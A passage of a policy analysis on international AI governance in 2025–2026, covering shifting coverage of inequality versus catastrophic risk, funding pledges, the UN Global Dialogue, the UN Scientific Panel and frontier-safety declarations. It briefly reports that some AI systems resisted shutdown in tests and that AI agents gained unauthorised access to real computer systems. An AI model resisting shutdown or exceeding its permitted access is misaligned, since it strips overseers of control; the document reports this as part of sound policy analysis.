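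The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave each of these subjects its own section, but the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) did not. The table shows the number of pages on each subject in the chapter on risks, based on the two editions' contents pages. It leaves out a section on open models, which moved to another chapter in 2026.

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
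|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | 0 |
| Market concentration | 5 | 0 |
| Gap between countries in AI research and development | 4 | 0 |
| **All four inequality subjects** | **26 (30%)** | **5 (10%)** |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | 26 (30%) | 22 (43%) |
| Fabricated content, manipulation, unreliable systems | 14 (16%) | 17 (33%) |
| Environment, privacy, copyright | 21 (24%) | 0 |
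| Human autonomy | 0 | 7 (14%) |
| **Total** | **87** | **51** |

The 2025 report gave as much space to the four subjects closest to inequality as to the three closest to catastrophe. According to Computer Weekly, it also described "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour behind AI models, which workers in low-income countries often do with few protections while platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour. A process that began with fear of catastrophe thus gave governments a fuller account of inequality than the Bletchley Declaration had.

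In 2026, coverage of the inequality subjects shrank to a fifth of its former length, while coverage of the three catastrophic subjects fell by only four pages. The change is a little smaller than the page counts suggest, because the five pages on labour include a passage on inequality between countries, and the section on fabricated content covers intimate images made without consent. The labour passage cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. But bias and market concentration no longer have their own sections.

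Bengio explained that, after extensive consultation, the writers had narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted it to complement the work of the UN's Scientific Panel, which would cover broader concerns. The Bletchley organisers had also said that others would deal with present harms, but this time a UN body had that role, and it did go on to report on discrimination and the AI divide. Those subjects moved from one report to the other, so an official who wants the whole picture now has to read both.

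The timing also makes it unlikely that concern about catastrophe simply displaced attention to present harms. The writers narrowed their report between the Paris and New Delhi summits, when governments were talking less about safety, so growing alarm among diplomats is a poor explanation for the change.

### Money pledged and money paid

Comparing money is harder because most of the well-known figures are announcements. The table separates sums in government budgets, donors' pledges and targets named by officials. For most of the pledges, the amount that recipients have received is unconfirmed.

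| Programme | Amount announced | Kind of commitment | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophic and security risks* | | | |
| British task force, later the AI Security Institute (2023) | £100 million | Government budget | Some; the institute employs staff and tests models |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | C$50 million over five years | Government budget | Unconfirmed |
| *Present harms and the AI divide* | | | |
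| AI for Africa, Britain and partners (2023) | £80 million | Pledge by several donors | Unconfirmed |
| Ten foundations, announced by Kamala Harris (2023) | $200 million | Pledge with no timetable | Unconfirmed |
| Current AI, for AI in the public interest (2025) | $400 million | First pledges by governments, foundations and companies | Unconfirmed |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, for Africa (2026) | $10 billion, as its name suggests | Target | Unconfirmed |
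| UN Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building (proposed) | $3 billion | Target | Nothing |

On a rough comparison of announcements made around the Bletchley summit, donors pledged about 2.4 times as much for present harms and the AI divide as Britain had budgeted for frontier safety. The foundations' $200 million was worth about £160 million at the exchange rate of the time, and the £80 million for Africa brought the total to about £240 million. The British task force had a budget of £100 million.

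The ratio is less favourable than it looks. A budget is a firmer commitment than a pledge, and the foundations may have counted grants they would have made anyway. The comparison also leaves out other governments, AI companies' safety work and private donations for research on catastrophic risk. Including all of these could reverse the ratio.

The larger programmes are further from having money to spend. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries in October 2026. They aim to "mobilise" funds, which usually includes loans and private investment that a government or its citizens may have to repay.

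A difference between two budgets does not show that one took money from the other. ChatGPT's success could have increased both, by making ministers worry about dangerous models and aid agencies worry about countries that have none of their own. We also do not know how Britain would otherwise have spent the task force's £100 million. It might have gone to science or defence, in which case funding the task force took nothing from data workers in Nairobi. When the British government announced a cut to foreign aid in February 2025, it said it needed the money for defence.

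Public and philanthropic spending on both catastrophic risk and present harms is also tiny compared with commercial investment. Companies and governments announced more than $200 billion of investment at the New Delhi summit, and the UN's target of $3 billion for all developing countries is about 1.5% of that. Closing every safety institute would free very little money by comparison.

One British decision comes closer to a case of concern about catastrophe displacing work on a present harm. In 2025 the AI Security Institute gave up its work on bias but kept its work on security, which came from the same budget. However, the government was also moving the institute towards crime and national security, which are present concerns. The decision shows that work on bias can lose funding when safety is defined more narrowly, but not that fear of extinction was the reason.

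### The UN fund

The UN's proposed fund has been without money since 2024, and its history does not suggest that the money went to safety instead. After negotiators removed the $100 million target from the Global Digital Compact, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. They also called for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", which put little pressure on governments.

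The Secretary-General answered with a report to the General Assembly on the need for financing, the existing supply and ways to fill the gap. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the proposals included voluntary contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, joint financing with development banks, and bonds that would let the fund borrow against future donations. Creditors could also forgive a country's debt if it spent the money on AI capacity. Under another proposal, the fund would release grants only as recipients met agreed goals.

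That last condition would reassure donors but could be a problem for the countries that need the fund most. A ministry with no computing power and few trained staff may need the money before it can meet its first goal.

In February 2026 Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the fund's target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, UN News reported. This was 30 times the figure that negotiators had removed from the Compact, and about 24 times Britain's first £100 million for its task force. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a capacity-building fund at the General Assembly in September, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Her country could expect to benefit, so her support did not bring the fund closer to having a donor.

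The fund was still a proposal on 23 November 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported from a summit in Barbados. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will soon lose its best-known advocate. Governments' reluctance to pay was clear from the first talks on the Compact, and it explains the delay well enough without supposing that safety work competed with the fund.

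### The missing evidence

Evidence could settle the displacement claim only if it showed that someone had chosen to give money or attention to catastrophic risks instead of present harms. A finance ministry's papers might show that officials rejected a programme for data workers and gave the same money to a safety institute. Diplomatic records might show that a host removed a session on discrimination to make room for one on biological weapons. Either would be stronger evidence than any comparison of the total money or attention each cause receives.

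Researchers could also repeat the Zurich experiments with officials and give them a fixed budget to divide. The results would support the critics if officials who had read about extinction took money from work on bias, but not if they took it from road-building or defence. Including officials from Kenya or Indonesia would matter as much as changing the task, since every participant so far has been American or British.

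Researchers could also compare governments over time. Several countries opened safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 while similar countries did not, so researchers could check whether spending on preventing discrimination, labour inspection or AI for development then grew more slowly in the countries with institutes. They would need figures for money actually paid that each country reports in the same way. For the £80 million promised to Africa, they would need a public list of who received how much and in which year.

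## The first UN Global Dialogue, July 2026

In early 2026, the UN asked governments, companies and campaigners to pick the most urgent themes for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A related question, which nobody has yet asked officials, is how they would divide a fixed budget between catastrophic risk and present harms. The Dialogue, created by a resolution in August 2025, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

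### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. There were over 3,000 participants in all, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. Two other sources give higher figures. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states. It cites the same UN page for its figures, so the UN has probably lowered its count since. CADE's news item on the official record of the meeting, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, also gives the lower numbers.

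All 193 UN member states could attend, but by the official count about 30 did not, although Tanner and colleagues wrote that the UN had convened all of them. Attendance was still far broader than at any AI summit. Twenty-eight governments attended the Bletchley summit, and 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months before the Dialogue.

ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that Guterres said at the opening that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table "for the first time". This is an overstatement, because every UN member already had a seat in the General Assembly when it adopted the Global Digital Compact and two resolutions on AI in 2024. The Dialogue was new because it was a UN meeting devoted to governing AI and included companies and campaigners.

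A narrower version of his point is true. The UN's Advisory Body had counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. If all 163 delegations came from UN members, only 30 members were missing, so at least 88 of those 118 countries attended. The Dialogue therefore reached most of the governments that the earlier forums had left out, although those governments had already dealt with AI at the UN.

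The organisers supported a selected group of participants from developing countries who could not have afforded the trip alone. The money or services came from four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry and two German political foundations, Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll. This is a narrow base of support for a forum whose legitimacy rests on universal participation.

The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western governments that usually dominate such meetings. The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the AI divide, safety, and human rights. One governmental and one non-governmental participant co-chaired the discussion of each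 theme.

### What the consultation asked and found

The co-chairs began consulting in January 2026 and had received 1,532 written submissions by the end of April. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Governments cannot have sent many, since one submission from every UN member would have made up only about an eighth of the total.

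The form listed the seven themes in the Assembly's resolution and asked respondents to choose up to four as priorities for urgent action and explain their choice. Respondents chose "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" most often, followed by "AI capacity-building". According to the ITU, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency and human oversight were also popular choices, as were AI's social and economic effects.

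The ITU announced the order of the themes but not their scores, so the gap between first and second place could be wide or very small. The form did not ask respondents to rank the themes, so "first" presumably means the theme ticked by the most members of a group. Respondents could tick both safety and capacity-building, as CCIA (2026), an American association of technology companies, did. The result therefore does not show that campaigners would give up capacity-building to get more safety.

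The two themes listed first on the form also ranked highest in the results. People often favour the options they read first, so the order may have inflated support for both. This cannot easily explain why governments answered differently from everyone else, since they chose from the same seven themes.

The consultation is evidence against the idea that rich governments impose a focus on safety on the rest of the world. Governments were the only group that did not rank safety first, and support for it came mostly from organisations and individuals who had volunteered their views. But the published ranking does not divide each group by region, so African campaigners may have put safety first, or European ones may have raised its overall rank.

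Respondents also meant different things by "safety". CCG (2026), a technology law centre in Delhi, asked the UN to move "beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity". It wanted the UN to prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, and to consider the exploitation of data labellers and its effects on women. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) began its case for safety with the growing evidence of AI harms in the latest International AI Safety Report. The CCIA did not tick human rights or transparency, but proposed discussing both under AI safety.

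A respondent who ticked safety could therefore have been asking for better treatment of data labellers, an issue that critics of Bletchley had accused the safety agenda of ignoring. The consultation is good evidence that demand for protection from AI is widespread, but much weaker evidence that people outside rich countries want governments to put catastrophic risk first.

The governments' answer is easier to interpret because most UN members are developing countries, and many had been asking for training, computing power and money since the talks on the Global Digital Compact. A ministry would receive some of that help directly. Campaigners are more likely to hear from people an AI system has already harmed, which probably explains part of the difference.

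### What governments said

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement. EJIL: Talk! points out that the statement also omitted the words "dignity" and "freedom". By contrast, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

The division was not simply between rich and poor countries. Japan and Türkiye also left human rights out of their statements, as did a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. Uruguay went further than its own bloc, the Group of 77.

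Leaving out a subject also does not mean opposing it. A bloc of that size needs wording that all its members accept, and those members had joined the consensus in 2024 on a resolution that called on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Still, the omission shows what many governments put first when they speak together. Cheaper computing power for Indonesia would not give a delivery rider in Jakarta a way to challenge an app that suspends his account. A universal forum gives his government a seat, but his government may prefer to raise other issues there.

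The legal scholars found that many of the statements shared the theme of universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. They think this theme could lead to commitments because it fits the UN's development work. However, they found very little about where countries might cooperate to keep AI development from endangering peace or security. Governments in Geneva therefore said little about the largest risks, and they also addressed rights unevenly.

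The European Union also asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent, which is not literally true. But the US government had sent its vice-president to Paris and its science adviser to New Delhi, so sending a less senior official suggests that the meeting mattered little to it.

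In a United Nations transcript, a speaker from Latin America and the Caribbean connected safety with inequality more directly than the blocs did. The speaker said tests must cover regional forms of Spanish, Portuguese, and Indigenous and Creole languages to protect people whose languages have little digital data. The speaker also warned that respect for national context must not excuse systems that cannot recognise one another's safeguards. A small country could not test every model itself, so it would need to be able to trust tests that others had done properly.

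### The co-chairs' summary

As the resolution provided, López and Tammsaar ended the Dialogue with their own summary instead of a negotiated declaration. They published the 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN, this design lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation.

The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence". The table lists them beside the meeting's four themes, using the wording in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

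| Theme in Geneva | Nearest area of convergence |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and effects of AI | AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access |
| The AI divide | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and compatible rules | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone; cooperation should make approaches inclusive and compatible |
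| Human rights, transparency and oversight | Everyone must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life |

Most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, yet the four areas include no agreement on testing models, on dangerous capabilities or on keeping control of AI systems. The nearest area concerns cooperation in general. Another area is devoted to the AI divide, which matters most to governments. The emphasis of the co-chairs' account of the first Dialogue is therefore almost the opposite of that of the Bletchley Declaration, whose practical plans concerned frontier models.

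Human rights are on the list although the largest bloc had not mentioned them in its statement, so "convergence" overstates the agreement. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation quotes the co-chairs' acknowledgement that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Child protection, the easiest part of the rights agenda to support, stood out among the recurring themes. It had also featured prominently at the G7 summit in Évian three weeks before the Dialogue.

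The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. The signatories at New Delhi had solved this problem by promising very little, and governments in Geneva avoided it because they did not have to sign anything.

At the Dialogue, Guterres launched a pledge on child safety and a network for exchanging help with capacity-building, and again pressed for the unfunded global fund. He also called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030 and for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution had excluded from the Dialogue's remit. A UN website gathered more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments, companies and others. All are voluntary, and because the total mixes commitments with announcements,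 it is a poor measure of how much new work anyone will do.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued in September that the risks were "at our front door" and that a roadmap for dealing with them already existed. A question for the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is whether governments will adopt one. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will have the harder task of seeking agreement among governments.

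### What civil society asked for

Campaigners from the Global South wanted concrete outcomes as well as a seat for their governments. In *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, called for stronger accountability for large technology companies, robust protection for workers, and money for capacity-building. In its earlier *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026), the coalition suggested building on the proposed fund and tracking what donors actually pay, which would help settle the disputes over money.

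The same submission objected to the UN's practice of grouping campaigners and companies as "non-state stakeholders", because the two do not have equal power or access. The complaint is fair, since the UN's count of more than 1,000 stakeholder entities in Geneva gives a large AI company the same weight as a small group of data workers.

After the session, civil society groups published a joint account of the discussions and the gaps they saw. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that AI may reinforce inequality globally and locally, and that developers should draw on the experience of women, Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups. The civil society groups also asked governments to name AI's environmental footprint explicitly at the second session, arguing that environmental damage often falls on workers and communities far from the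 people who benefit most (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*).

Aneja and Gupta, of Digital Futures Lab in India, made the more fundamental criticism that the UN assumed more access to AI is desirable in itself, and that a country with little access merely has a deficit to overcome. They took the organisers' decision to place opportunities and the AI divide ahead of safety and human rights as a sign of this assumption. In their view, the assumption obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads.

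The two researchers, who are from a developing country, complained that the UN had put access before safety, which reverses part of the earlier criticism that Bletchley's focus on safety pushed aside the needs of developing countries. Their idea of safety includes protection from surveillance, exploitation and corporate power, so they were not asking for a return to Bletchley. Spreading AI quickly could increase those harms even as it narrowed the gap between countries.

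Aneja and Gupta also found that participants rarely identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed, whether frontier companies or governments that use AI badly, and said little about military uses or domestic surveillance. Military AI was outside the Dialogue's remit, but surveillance was within it. Many of the governments present practise surveillance, and a forum that depends on their goodwill has an obvious reason to avoid the subject. Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosure, enforceable red lines and formal ways for communities to submit evidence.

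PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) focuses on AI production, arguing that the UN needs some oversight of the places where companies develop frontier AI, nearly all of them in the United States and China. It compares this with nuclear power in 1953, when Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to let outsiders in. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating four years later because each had decided it was better to see what the other was doing.

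The precedent shows that rivals can change their minds. It is less helpful as a guide to AI, because governments ran the nuclear programmes of 1953, while private companies run most frontier AI. Inspectors would also have to look for something harder to find than uranium. But the argument is still useful, because the 163 delegations that discussed AI in Geneva gained no right to examine an AI model, and neither more seats nor more training would give them one.

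### The Scientific Panel's report

The Dialogue opened with a presentation by the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which had published its 59-page preliminary report on 1 July. The UN had chosen the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Panel took inequality and loss of control equally seriously. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports the Panel's warning that AI's benefits will not be shared fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and institutions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained in a United Nations statement that benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, he said, the same technology can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others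 built without them in mind.

According to Rudaw, the Panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) led with a similar finding, that nobody can currently guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Few powerful technologies come with a guarantee, and the lack of one does not establish how likely a loss of control is. The resistance to shutdown is more informative, although a system that resists in a test may be far from escaping control in use. The Panel's strongest reason for concern is the difference in pace. It reports that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, their capacity grows roughly three-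 to eightfold between the Panel's annual main reports.

This leads to what the Panel describes as a dilemma about evidence, in which policymakers need evidence to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. The same reasoning applies to present harms. The Panel documents links between flattering chatbots and severe damage to mental health, and regulators who wait for conclusive studies will leave more people exposed.

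None of the UN's main AI texts of 2024 and 2025 had mentioned loss of control. In this report, the Panel, which the General Assembly created, presented this risk to delegations from 163 countries. Participants at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues convened in July noted that the Panel had extended the UN's view of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Governments could now receive a scientific assessment of frontier risk without belonging to the summits' network of safety institutes.

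The Panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise its evidence. They had little choice, since the Assembly had told the Panel to be "non-prescriptive". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise describes the Panel's task as recording where scientists agree and differ. This restraint probably helps to keep rival governments involved, but it leaves the central dispute to politicians. A minister can cite the Panel to support spending on model testing or on rural clinics, but the Panel will not advise which to fund first. Guterres, who was free to be blunter, told governments "do not wait", UN News reported.

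A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that first proposed such a panel, so at least one of the critics was not hostile to the idea.

The Assembly's rules on conflicts of interest and on shared employers and nationalities reduce the most obvious kinds of influence, but readers cannot tell from them how members chose their evidence or settled their disagreements. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two assessments about a risk is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had different leaders. Ressa brings a different background to the Panel, having worked on disinformation and press freedom.

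The Panel planned to follow the report with shorter briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well different governance instruments work. It had begun to publish thematic briefs by mid-November, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The environment and child safety are present concerns, and the brief on governance instruments could serve any agenda, so the Panel turned next to existing harms despite its attention to loss of control in July.

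## Developing countries and frontier AI safety, autumn 2026

In July 2026 the Scientific Panel told governments that nobody could guarantee human control over AI. AI agents had recently gained unauthorised access to real computer systems when leaders met in September for the UN General Assembly, which made the warning seem less remote. At the same meetings, developing countries asked for computing power, skills and a part in writing the rules. Over the next two months, some governments began to treat frontier safety and these demands as one problem, while others feared that safety would become an excuse to exclude them.

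### The September debates

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements to the Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Global Issues reported that in November Amandeep Singh Gill put the number of leaders who mentioned AI at 135, up from three in 2017. He may have included leaders who raised the subject elsewhere during the week. Both figures count mentions, so they show little about what speakers wanted. They include both President Javier Milei of Argentina, who promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, who called for a UN convention on it.

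Days before the session, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". Like Kamala Harris in 2023, he used "existential" more broadly than usual, but he did not choose between loss of control and inequality.

On 23 September France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Guterres warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the outside speakers' remarks. Yoshua Bengio named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that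 people can monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Bengio's list included concentrated power, one of the main concerns of the summits' critics since 2023. The Council has only 15 members, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan then held elected seats, and both spoke at the meeting about who would control the technology.

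### What developing countries asked for

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for AI because AI will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar demand for Africa and linked it to the continent's minerals. In the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, the Congolese prime minister also linked AI infrastructure to minerals, including cobalt.

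Both suggested that the AI industry needs something from Africa. Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, but the metal goes mainly into batteries, so it probably gives its government more leverage over car makers than over AI companies.

Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technologies that others design. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), she did not want them simply to receive standards they had played too small a part in creating, because she feared that AI would reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades.

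Bangladesh was more concerned with access. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman asked for technology transfer, training and affordable technology to keep the digital divide from becoming an AI divide. His foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the Assembly's debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. His questions about risk and accountability would suit a safety summit equally well.

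Nigeria objected to putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health, education, farming and productivity. Three years earlier, Tinubu's government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm, so either the government's view had changed or it had never taken the text as a reason for caution.

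How much Nigeria would lose from caution over AI depends on what AI can do for its economy, and estimates differ widely. According to Dunya News, the World Bank has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year. The World Bank's forecast depends on countries closing their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Slower development of frontier models would not directly affect any of these, so it is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most Nigerians.

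There was no single Global South position on frontier safety. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them, which suits a country with a large market and its own developers. Malawi has the same right but lacks the computing power to exercise it. Kenya and South Africa signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models in the same week that Nigeria warned of paranoia.

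### Pacing and gatekeeping

In his farewell address to world leaders, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, or slowing frontier development enough for safety work to keep up. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took such calls seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

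The worry is that a slowdown could preserve the lead of those who started first, even if its rules treat everybody alike. A slowdown needs a limit on how capable a model may become without further checks, and somebody has to set that limit and decide who may pass it. Companies that have already built powerful models will probably keep them, while a developer in Karachi who reaches the limit five years later may face tests and fees that those companies avoided. Until then, her country depends on foreign models, whose owners can cite safety as a respectable reason to withhold the best ones.

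The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan never joined, is an obvious precedent, since it let five states keep their nuclear weapons while others promised not to build any. Dar's government also had more recent examples to consider. In 2025 China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American limits on chip exports, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

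Dependence is a problem for richer countries too. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies that adopt foreign frontier systems become vulnerable to data theft, restrictions on service and the selective withholding of the most advanced capabilities, while those that limit adoption risk falling irreversibly behind.

Some safety campaigners' proposals show why newcomers might worry. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to license AI developers before they build a system and again before they release it, and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Google could more easily afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply than a start-up in Dhaka could. But Aguirre wants every country to enforce these rules, so Bangladesh would also have the power to refuse Google.

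One reply to Dar is that access to frontier AI is already restricted. American companies choose who may use their most capable models, and the G7 discussed a list of "trusted partners" at Évian without any agreement to slow development. Faster development would not require anyone to share the results.

Another reply is that a slowdown would fall mainly on the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. It would not stop a Nigerian hospital from using existing models, and developers behind the frontier would gain time to catch up if the restrictions covered only the leaders. A fixed limit on capability would eventually restrict the developers catching up too, so the objection would apply again unless governments revised the limit or helped newcomers pay for the tests.

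It also matters who controls access. A UN convention like the one Erdoğan wants could give the decision to a body in which Pakistan has a vote, but it would achieve little without the United States, which rejects such schemes. The Uppsala memo recommends that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. This would give buyers another supplier, though the poorest countries would still lack access unless the partners admitted them or sold to them on fair terms. Milei would object to a UN body just as much, since he opposes letting any government limit what others can create.

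Dar's argument is therefore stronger as a condition on pacing than as a reason to reject it, and he used it roughly that way. Governments could meet much of that condition by guaranteeing access to tested models and giving outsiders a vote on where to set the limits.

### The American position

The United States rejected both sides of this discussion. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that he described existential risk, along with social equity and climate "catastrophism", as an "ideological fixation".

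The administration had given its reasons in an AI plan that July. The administration argued that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. It preferred to set standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. A ministry might gain a great deal from this, but its sovereignty would depend on continued supply from the United States.

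A year later the position had hardly changed. Dunya News reports that President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China instead called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China had its own interest in this, because rules that need broad agreement would reduce American influence.

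The American example counts against the idea that a government will care more about inequality once it stops worrying about catastrophe. Washington dismissed both concerns, probably because other governments cite both as grounds for international rules. It was still willing to deal with AI risk in private. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed incidents with China that same week, and in November he joined a French meeting on frontier safety. The administration seems to object more to universal rules than to cooperation on risk in general.

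### Two declarations and a bilateral channel

Three arrangements on frontier risk appeared within about seven weeks. None is a treaty.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | US-China channel | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 25 September | 9 November |
| Led by | Finland and Norway | United States and China | France |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | None announced | A common framework, with published findings |
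| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious cases | Direct communication between the two governments | Common classification, faster alerts |
| Access for other countries | Expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | None announced | More accessible methods and results |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the shortest text and gives the most weight to the AI divide. Its signatories want to address risks "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed level of capability.

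In their Bletchley declaration, governments had welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries, but separately from their plans for frontier safety work. The Call's signatories made access to testing in every region part of the safety programme itself, but they offered no money for it and did not mention discrimination, working conditions or jobs. Their concern for equality is almost entirely about the gap between countries.

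Leaders from 20 countries, about three-quarters of them rich, signed the call at its launch, as did the European Commission. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries among these first signatories, and none were from Latin America or South Asia. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. Most frontier developers are in countries whose governments have not signed, so the signatories can refuse to buy a model or let it into their markets, but they cannot inspect a laboratory in California.

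The understanding between Washington and Beijing covers the countries that host those laboratories. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security.

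After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, with another round of talks due by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Beijing did not immediately comment. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents ended their summit without a formal AI agreement.

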